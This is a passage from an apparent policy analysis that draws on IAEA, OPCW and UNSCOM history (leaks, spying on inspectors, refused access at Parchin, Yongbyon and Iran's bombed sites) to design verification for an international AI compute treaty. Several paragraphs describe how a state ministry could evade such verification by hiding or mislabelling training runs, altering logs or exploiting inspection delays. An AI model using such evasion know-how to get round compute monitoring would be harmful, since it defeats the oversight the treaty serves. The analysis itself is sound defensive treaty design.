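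Russia has publicly used confidential OPCW material. The day after the Dutch interrupted the GRU team, Lavrov read aloud from a laboratory report on the Skripal poisoning. He said the laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent once used by Western armies, and suggested that this, rather than a Novichok nerve agent, had poisoned the Skripals. A few days later, the OPCW explained that the BZ was in a control sample it had sent to test the laboratory's work. The leak thus forced the OPCW to reveal part of its quality control. An AI treaty body that mixed invented declarations with real ones to test its reviewers might have to reveal the test if a government quoted an invented one.

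A diagram of nuclear explosion yield calculations, published by the Associated Press in November 2012, is harder to classify. The AP's sources said it came from Iran. According to *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012), the AP received it from officials of "a country critical of Iran's atomic program". Diplomats in Vienna speculated that Israeli or other officials wanted to obstruct negotiations with Iran. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably already received and assessed the document, but Amano would neither confirm nor deny it. Physicists soon pointed out that the diagram's figures were inconsistent with each other.

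The IAEA may well not have leaked the diagram, since the country that gave it to the agency could have given another copy to the press. The agency's reputation suffered anyway. Iran's ambassador told the Board that Western governments wanted "intelligence-driven safeguards" to look into other countries' national security, and Russia was already using the same phrase. Hibbs argues that governments will accept the agency's use of outside intelligence only if they trust it to handle the material properly. An AI treaty body that relied on tips about hidden chips would be just as vulnerable to a member that sent it a document and then leaked the same document to a newspaper.

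### Iran's complaint to the IAEA

In its February 2021 letter, which the IAEA circulated to its members, Iran objected to detailed reporting and to former staff, and recalled a complaint it had made in 2005. It had said then that Western media always received the director general's reports before the Board met, and had asked the agency to consider "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities". Iran said the problem had grown worse by 2021.

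Iran made thirteen proposals in the letter. Some would reduce the number of people who see reports, for example by restricting them to members of the Board and protecting the copies sent to the UN Security Council. Others would give Iran more control. It wanted a delegation to visit the agency and see how it protected Iranian information. Iran also asked for an investigation of Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards, but did not name any document he had supposedly disclosed. It also proposed a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's.

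The IAEA circulated the letter as Iran had requested, without a rebuttal. Iran is right that the leaks happen, as the Russian ambassador's remark confirms. But meeting its demand for less detail would also have made the agency's findings vaguer at a time when inspectors had unanswered questions about Iran's past nuclear work. A commission that mediates disputes would probably not have identified an anonymous diplomat either.

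The reference to armed attacks looks different after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The leaks did not reveal the sites' locations. An Iranian opposition group had made Natanz public in 2002, and Western governments announced the Fordow plant in 2009. Detailed reports on what each hall contained might have helped the attackers choose targets, but both countries also had their own intelligence on Iran, and outsiders cannot tell how much each source contributed.

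Iran has made the graver accusation that the IAEA gave Israel the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom were later assassinated. Iranian media published the claim in June 2025, the day before the Israeli attacks began, citing what they described as captured Israeli documents. Outsiders could not authenticate the documents. Some scientists' names were also public, since a 2007 Security Council sanctions resolution listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who was assassinated in 2020, and Fereydoun Abbasi, who survived a bombing in 2010.

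Iranian officials also blamed the agency's critical report of May 2025 for preparing the ground for the attack. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, replied that nobody could believe a report had caused the war, and that it had contained little new. Iran nevertheless passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A treaty body can therefore lose access over an unproven allegation of a leak. It might reduce that risk by recording engineers' job titles instead of their names wherever titles are enough.

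### The agency's own papers in Tehran

Iran has also been accused of taking secrets from the IAEA. In May 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that Iranian officials had obtained internal agency documents and circulated them between 2004 and 2006, while inspectors were investigating suspected weapons work. According to the newspaper, the officials used them to prepare cover stories and falsify records. The documents were in an archive that Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. After the report, Israel's prime minister published some of them, and Iran dismissed the Israeli claims as lies.

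That evidence came from Iran's main enemy, so outsiders had reason to be cautious about it. But in May 2025, the IAEA itself told its Board that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Grossi said publicly that this was incompatible with the spirit of cooperation. The agency did not explain how Iran had obtained the documents.

One possibility is that Iran got the documents in the archive from inspectors' equipment. The Associated Press reported in May 2011 that the IAEA was investigating whether Iranian officials had tampered with phones and laptops that inspectors left unattended during visits. Nobody has shown that the documents came from these devices, and some are older than the suspected tampering. But any notes an inspector brings into a country are within reach of its security service.

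These documents may be more useful to a cheating state than another country's declaration, because they show what the inspectors already know. Suppose the defence ministry has run its cluster for 46 days and learns that the treaty body has electricity records for only the first 30. The ministry can invent an explanation for those 30 days and omit the rest. If it learns which segments of training the inspectors intend to replay, it can prepare those and leave the others false.

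### Spies on the inspection team

The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM relied heavily on governments, which lent it most of its experts and paid their salaries. The United States also lent it U-2 spy planes. When Iraq hid documents and equipment, inspectors began to intercept radio messages from the Iraqi security units they believed were moving these items. They needed help from American, British and Israeli intelligence to collect or interpret the messages.

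The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so an intercepted message about moving a truckload of files could also reveal how his bodyguards worked. In January 1999 The Boston Globe and The Washington Post reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to gather intelligence on the Iraqi leadership. In March, The Washington Post reported that American agents, without telling UNSCOM, had hidden equipment in its remote monitoring system to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

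American officials said they had helped UNSCOM at its request and denied using it to bring down the Iraqi government. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM from 1997, denied that he had let any state use it for spying. Much of the newspapers' evidence came from unnamed officials, and the UN never published a finding that settled the matter. But Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use inspections for their own purposes, including finding Saddam. His account is the most damaging because he had run UNSCOM and had no obvious reason to take Iraq's side.

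UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission that employed its own inspectors as UN staff. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them any in return. His rule is nearly the opposite of the MIRI draft's duty to share everything with Washington and Beijing.

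The Iraqi case is also relevant to the devices that researchers propose for data centres. UNSCOM's monitoring cameras had a legitimate purpose and needed to transmit signals out of Iraq, which made them a convenient place to hide a receiver. A power meter or network recorder installed with permission in the ministry's server room could hide one too. It would help if both sides inspected the device before sealing it, but a quick examination could miss a chip that an intelligence service had altered during manufacture. It would be safer to buy ten devices, let the ministry choose one at random to install, and take the others apart.

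### What these cases leave out

None of these cases involved the publication of a state's complete declaration. Most of the lost material was something that inspectors or governments had written about a country:

| Case | What got out | Did it come from a declaration? | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA server, 2012 | Contact details of experts | No | The hackers published them |
| GRU team in The Hague, 2018 | Nothing, as far as is publicly known | No | Dutch intelligence caught the team |
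| Skripal laboratory report, 2018 | One test result | No | Lavrov read it aloud |
| Douma papers, 2018–2019 | Drafts, emails and Highly Protected evidence | No | Websites published some, and an inquiry found the rest |
| IAEA reports on Iran | Findings and figures | Partly | Newspapers quoted them |
| Diagram on Iran, 2012 | An alleged weapons calculation | No | The Associated Press published it |
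| IAEA papers in Iran, 2004–2006 | The agency's internal documents | Not as far as is publicly known | Israel stole Iran's archive |
| UNSCOM, 1990s | Iraqi military communications | No | Officials and inspectors spoke to reporters |

The distinction between a report and a declaration is less reassuring in the Natanz case, because the report that Reuters obtained quoted Iran's own letter about its centrifuges. The public therefore learned what Iran had declared two days earlier. If an AI treaty body summarised the ministry's file in a report to governments, a leak of that report could reveal the number of chips and the dates even if the file itself stayed secure. The Douma case shows that raw evidence can leak too. The files on the USB stick were the mission's own material, and they reached people outside the organisation months before anyone published the assessment.

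The list is also certainly incomplete. Parastoo announced its theft because it wanted attention. An intelligence service that steals a declaration normally wants nobody to know, and may want to keep reading later ones. The Dutch ministry said that governments rarely publicize such discoveries. In the Iranian case, the first public report came about sixteen years after the agency's papers circulated, and only because another intelligence service robbed a warehouse. A similar theft from the OPCW in 2015, if one occurred, might still be unknown.

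States that want to hide something have reason to exaggerate leaks, because a complaint about confidentiality can make a refusal to cooperate sound reasonable, whether or not a leak has done any harm. The public record omits successful thefts and includes accusations that may be false, so counting cases will not produce a reliable rate of loss.

An AI treaty body that stored model checkpoints would face a greater risk of theft than the record of past inspectorates suggests, because intelligence services would spend much more to get checkpoints than chemical declarations. Even if inspectorates did keep those declarations secret, that offers little reassurance about checkpoints.

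### Which arrangement each loss would damage most

Hackers would do the most damage if all member states received one another's declarations, because the risk grows with the number of holders. A single custodian is easier to defend, but it would still be a poor place to store checkpoints and training code, because it would hold those of every member.

Leaks by governments are also mainly a reason not to share information with them, since a custodian that published only brief conclusions would give diplomats much less to pass to reporters. But a custodian that suspected a violation would have to explain why to governments, and that is when they have the strongest reasons to leak. The IAEA was meant to keep safeguards information from other states, but its reports on Iran leak because it has to explain its suspicions to a Board of governments.

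A dissenting insider hurts the custodian more than anyone else. If other governments can't read the file, they have only the staff's word that the ministry complied, and an inspector who publicly says her superiors suppressed evidence gives them reason to doubt it. The custodian must then either disclose the secrets it promised to protect or leave the accusation unanswered. Governments that hold the declaration themselves can check some of what the dissenter says.

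If the declaring state keeps the secrets, hackers would find little to steal from the treaty body, but that state's ministry would have more to gain from spying on the inspectors. Sealed files and random replays work only if the state can't predict what the inspectors will compare them with. The inspectors would bring their notes and instruments to the ministry's building, where the state would control the network and the rooms, and it would probably control their hotel too.

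The same arrangement is the most vulnerable to the kind of spying that occurred under UNSCOM. It replaces documents with visits and devices, and under the MIRI draft the inspectors would include representatives of the rival power. A Chinese ministry that kept its training data in a locked cabinet would still have to admit American inspectors to the room. Independent staff and jointly tested equipment would reduce the risk, but the United States could then no longer rely on the findings of its own inspectors.

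Leaving classified runs out of the treaty protects them from nearly all of these losses, because the treaty body would hold at most a national total. That total could still leak. It would also matter if the inspected state learned what others had found, because a ministry that knew how many of its chips the treaty body had traced could declare exactly that number.

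## Has secrecy blocked inspection or hidden violations?

Confidentiality rules can also protect a state that is breaking the treaty. North Korea, Iran and Syria have all kept inspectors away from sites or records that the inspectors considered important, though not all of the reasons they gave were about secrecy. Accused governments also complain that they have to answer intelligence reports they aren't allowed to read.

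### North Korea's waste sites

In May 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. It reported about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the equipment to check the date. One isotope of plutonium slowly decays into americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples pointed to at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had therefore left some plutonium out of its declaration, but the inspectors couldn't tell whether it was grams or kilograms.

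Inspectors might have been able to determine the amount from the operations' waste. American satellite photographs showed two sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, that looked like waste stores and that North Korea had apparently tried to disguise. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, which the agency can ask for when routine inspections haven't given it enough information. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work.

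The standard safeguards agreement has no general exception for military sites. IAEA officials showed the photographs to the Board of Governors in a closed meeting, and the Board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider leaving the treaty but imposed no penalty.

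The special inspection never took place. In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme but could put off accounting for its past until foreign contractors had built much of a new power station. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. Its claim of military secrecy blocked the inspection and very probably protected a violation. The IAEA still knew something was wrong, because it had found the contradiction at a site it could enter. An AI treaty body might likewise catch a false declaration from the records it can see but be unable to establish the size of the run the state omitted.

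### Three and a half years at Parchin

Parchin is a military complex near Tehran. In November 2011 the IAEA reported information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber there in 2000, for explosive tests that could help in designing a nuclear weapon. Early in 2012 the agency asked to see the building where the chamber was said to be. Iran replied that Parchin was a military site, that inspectors had already visited twice in 2005, and that both sides would have to agree on terms before another visit. The inspectors had seen other buildings on the 2005 visits.

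Over the following months, satellite images showed Iran demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and later laying asphalt. The IAEA warned that this work was seriously undermining its ability to find out what had happened there.

Iran allowed sampling in September 2015, as part of the settlement that accompanied its nuclear deal with six major powers. Iranian technicians took the samples without inspectors in the room, while the IAEA monitored the process. Amano, then the agency's director general, later visited the building and found it empty. A confidential arrangement between Iran and the agency set the terms. When US senators asked to see it, Amano declined because he had a legal duty to protect such documents. Critics in Congress could therefore claim that Iran was inspecting itself, and he couldn't answer them by showing the procedure.

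The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material in the building. Inspectors found no chamber, but the evidence didn't support Iran's explanation that the building had stored chemicals for making explosives. The IAEA's final assessment was that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to nuclear weapons until the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued until 2009. The Board then closed the file. Iran's main gain from the delay was that nobody can say what a visit in 2012 would have found.

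### What Syria left out

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 an international operation had shipped them out of the country. The OPCW had the unusual power to inspect any site in Syria that a member state named, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted.

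In 2014 the OPCW set up a small team to discuss gaps in Syria's declaration with the country's officials. Its experts found traces of nerve agents in samples from a research site where Syria had declared none. The officials revised their account several times and said that many old records no longer existed. In 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's leading technical expert, which held up the talks for well over a year. By 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven.

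Syria relied less on formal claims of secrecy than North Korea or Iran had. It left items out of its declaration, and inspectors had no complete list to check it against. The most damaging evidence came in 2020, when OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria must therefore have kept some of its stock or made more. OPCW member states suspended its voting rights in April 2021, seven years after inspectors began checking its declaration.

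Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. In 2025, OPCW teams visited declared and suspected sites, interviewed people who had worked in the chemical weapons programme and collected thousands of documents. The old government had declared fewer than 30 production sites. The OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved, but inspectors have to check each one. Israeli aircraft bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days of Assad's fall, which may have destroyed evidence.

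An omission from an AI declaration could be harder to expose than one from a chemical weapons declaration. Sarin leaves chemical traces where someone uses it, but a finished model's behaviour doesn't show how much computation was used to train it. If a defence ministry's model performed suspiciously well, the ministry could say it had used better training methods.

### Who enforces the rule against concealment?

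The OPCW policy on confidentiality forbids a state from using a confidential marking to conceal non-compliance. A marking also may not weaken the state's duty to demonstrate compliance.

The rule doesn't specify who enforces it. If the ministry marked its training logs Highly Protected because they showed a run of 46 days instead of 23, the Director-General could not lower the marking without the state's written consent. The breach procedure is little help, because marking a document too highly leaks nothing, and the Confidentiality Commission could normally only make a recommendation.

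That leaves the Convention's general powers against violations. The Executive Council can consider whether a state has abused its rights under the treaty and ask it to correct the problem by a set date. The conference can then suspend some of the state's rights, and either body can take a grave case to the UN. Governments make these decisions by vote or consensus, so enforcement depends on whether enough of them want to confront the state.

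The rule works better in practice because other members can still read declarations marked confidential, and any of them can notice a contradiction and raise it. If only the treaty body could read declarations, its staff would have to notice the abuse themselves. If the declaring state kept the file, even the staff might see the problem only during a visit.

An AI treaty could give this decision to a standing panel of cleared reviewers. They would read the disputed document where it was kept and decide within a few days whether inspectors needed particular passages to check the limit. If they did, the state would have to show inspectors those passages or be in breach of the treaty, but the document would stay classified.

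### A right that no state has used

The CWC provides a way to investigate omissions. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive and must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival, subject to managed access. The Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members agree within 12 hours.

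No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention came into force in 1997, although members have often accused one another of violations. The requesting state must say what it suspects and where, which could expose a source. If the inspectors find nothing, the requesting state is embarrassed and the accused state appears innocent, even if it cleared the building before they arrived. The accused state may also ask for an inspection in return.

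After nearly thirty years, governments may now see requesting an inspection as too grave a step to take. An AI treaty could avoid this by making short-notice inspections routine. Each state with a large stock of chips might have to accept two a year at sites chosen by other members, so that a request would not amount to an accusation.

### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors have not seen the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The IAEA stopped work in Iran when the attacks began on 13 June and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). In September 2025 Iran agreed in Cairo to procedures for inspecting all its declared facilities, including the damaged ones. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board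 passed another resolution on Iran's programme. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

Iran's stated reason is security. In a February 2026 letter, it told the IAEA that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". In September, its ambassador called safe access to the bombed facilities "materially impossible" and argued that the law of treaties lets a state suspend an obligation that unforeseen events have made impossible to perform (Najafi (2026), *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He also pointed out that the agency had withdrawn first, for safety reasons. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, maintains that Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

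Najafi's concern is reasonable for tunnels that may be unstable and may be bombed again, but Iran's refusal extends far beyond them. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes did not affect, including three units of the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Of all Iran's declared facilities, the agency was able to inspect only Bushehr in the months before its June 2026 report, even though attacks that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

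Iran also hasn't reported what happened to its enriched uranium, which it could do without giving inspectors access to its tunnels. The agency doesn't know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is. It offered to examine the plant's design at another location, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, but by June Iran had said nothing about the plant's status except that it had been attacked.

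An honest report on the uranium might endanger Iran, because it would show where to bomb next. Iranian officials regard demands for wartime inspections as an attempt to gather intelligence for more attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the suspension was a wartime measure and had nothing to do with secrecy. He also said the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the attacks, as reported in The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). That condition is political, because a condemnation would not make the tunnels safer.

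The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, but over a different matter, Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The Board needed another resolution to report this to the Security Council, and postponed it three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The resolution passed on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any action in the Council, so action there is unlikely, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

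In a report dated 13 November, the IAEA was still "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency suggested that Iran begin with gradual technical measures. Grossi had told the Security Council in October that reviving the Cairo procedures could help and that he was ready to consider Iran's legitimate safety and security concerns, according to the Persian version in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that inspectors had visited only one site, Bushehr, in the previous quarter.

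As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Iran has let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Before the attacks, Iran had roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency hasn't shown that Iran diverted any of this material, but it can't rule that out. The longer the gap in the record, the harder the stock will be to account for, even if inspectors return.

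### Accusations based on secret evidence

Iran and Russia argue that the greater danger is an inspectorate that acts on other countries' intelligence. The dispute began after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA. According to Maslov and Ustinov's *IAEA Verification Activities* (2020), the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told its Board that an agency relying only on Iraq's reports would have been a "paper tiger". He wanted governments to share their intelligence, and proposed that two specialists reporting directly to him screen it. Western states supported him, but many developing countries objected that the IAEA would be legitimising spying.

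In 1992 the Board confirmed that the IAEA could look for undeclared material as well as check declared material, but it didn't adopt Blix's call for all members to hand over what they knew. The agency gradually began to use such information anyway.

The argument resumed in 2012 over the state-level concept. Under this approach, the IAEA considers a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole to decide where to focus its effort, instead of repeating the same checks at every plant. Some governments suspected that the agency would use intelligence from their rivals to decide which states to inspect more closely.

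Maslov and Ustinov are Russian diplomats who wrote in a personal capacity but also set out their government's position. Russia wants the IAEA to use outside information to plan inspections and draw conclusions only if the agency is ready to defend that information in open discussion with member states. Otherwise, a government could plant false evidence against an enemy, and the accused could not expose it. Western governments call the proposal micromanagement.

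The IAEA answered in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) that the new approach would create no new rights or obligations, would apply to all states with safeguards agreements, and would keep material accounts at its core. Maslov and Ustinov report that the agency also described outside information as a small part of what it uses and promised to check it against other sources. In 2018 Amano said the IAEA took no information at face value.

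The six cases that Maslov and Ustinov list cast doubt on their claim that outside information was the basis for almost all of the Board's findings of non-compliance. Romania's new government revealed its predecessor's violation in 1992, and Libya admitted to a weapons programme in 2003. In North Korea, the agency's own samples contradicted the country's declaration before the Board saw any satellite photographs.

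Their worry about false evidence is better founded. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA letters that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency soon established that they were forgeries and told the Security Council. It caught the fraud partly because the letters contained errors that anyone could check and a better forger might have avoided, such as an official's name from the wrong period.

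Intelligence has also led inspectors to evidence of undeclared nuclear material. The archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 pointed to sites that Iran had not declared. When the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites in 2020, Iran dismissed the request as based on the "fabricated information" of intelligence services. It let inspectors in that summer, after the IAEA's Board had voted to demand access, and samples from both sites contained traces of processed uranium. The agency had collected the samples itself, so this evidence did not depend on whether the archive was authentic.

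### How long inspectors could wait for access

The CWC's timetable would give the ministry about five days between the minimum notice and access. In that time, its 512 H100s running at half speed could perform about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the limit. A company with 100,000 H100s could perform more than 2 × 10^25, over twenty times the limit. A deadline in an AI treaty should therefore depend on the number of chips, or the state should have to switch them off while it disputes access, much as the MIRI draft provides. A delay as long as the one at Parchin would give the ministry time for more than fifty 23-day runs.

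Switching off the chips would not stop the ministry from altering its logs. Unless it had already sealed them, it could change them in an afternoon, and satellites would not detect the change as they did Iran's work at Parchin.

Inspectors also need a deadline for answers. Syria admitted inspectors and then spent years discussing the same questions with them. An AI treaty could allow two weeks for a first answer and two more for supporting records. After that, an unanswered question would count as a failure to cooperate, and rewording an earlier answer would not extend the deadline.

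### Showing evidence to the accused and the accuser

Russia's proposal would protect accused states, but applying it to every tip would seriously weaken inspections. A government that had to defend its information in open discussion before an inspection would often withhold it to protect the source. An accused ministry could also use what it learned to remove evidence.

An AI treaty could instead set a stricter standard of evidence for finding a violation than for asking questions. A secret tip could justify asking the ministry about a particular building if a panel of cleared reviewers had read the full report and considered it credible. The ministry would learn the place, the dates and the suspected activity, but not who had supplied the tip. A finding that the ministry had exceeded the limit would have to be based on evidence it could examine and dispute, such as meter readings, chip counts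 or replayed segments of training.

The ministry might still object that it couldn't challenge the tip itself. In some British terrorism and immigration cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and contests it on behalf of the accused. Once the advocate has seen the evidence, rules severely restrict discussion with the accused, who may be the only person able to explain it. A special advocate for the ministry would have the same difficulty. That limitation is tolerable if the tip leads only to an inspection, but much less so if it could lead to sanctions.

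If inspectors cleared the ministry after reading logs that its rival couldn't see, the rival might suspect that the inspectors had been too trusting. To reduce that suspicion, the treaty body could publish its procedures in advance, including who copies the records, how inspectors choose the segments to replay and what result would count as a failure, while keeping the ministry's answers confidential. Amano might have had an easier time in Washington if Iran and the IAEA had agreed to publish the sampling procedure for Parchin and keep only sensitive site details secret.

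### When a state says no

Every government can see a refusal, so a refusal can support a finding without secret evidence. In June 2025, the IAEA Board found that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. Najafi objects that the agency never verified a diversion, but the Board did not need it to. An AI treaty needs a similar finding, because otherwise a ministry could keep inspectors out and point out that nobody had proved a run above 10^24 FLOP.

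Who makes the finding matters as well. The Board took less than two months to report North Korea to the Security Council, but fifteen months to report Iran after finding it in non-compliance. An AI treaty could require the head of the treaty body to announce on a fixed day that inspectors had not received access. Governments would still decide how to respond, but they could not postpone the announcement.

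This would tempt states to request inspections in the hope that a rival would refuse. The reviewers' check on tips and a limit on the number of requests would reduce that risk. A state could also leave the treaty, as North Korea threatened to do within weeks of receiving its deadline. A treaty could require states to keep accepting inspections during a notice period, but a government that had already decided to leave might refuse.

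The finding should also distinguish a state that refuses access from one that can't provide it. If a data centre had been bombed, the ministry could offer its chip register, its sealed records and interviews with staff at another location. The finding should treat a state that promptly made such offers differently from one that withheld everything, including records from undamaged sites. This will be hard to do if the ministry expects another attack. Since the MIRI draft allows military strikes as a last resort, a ministry could claim that telling inspectors where its remaining chips were would put the chips at risk.
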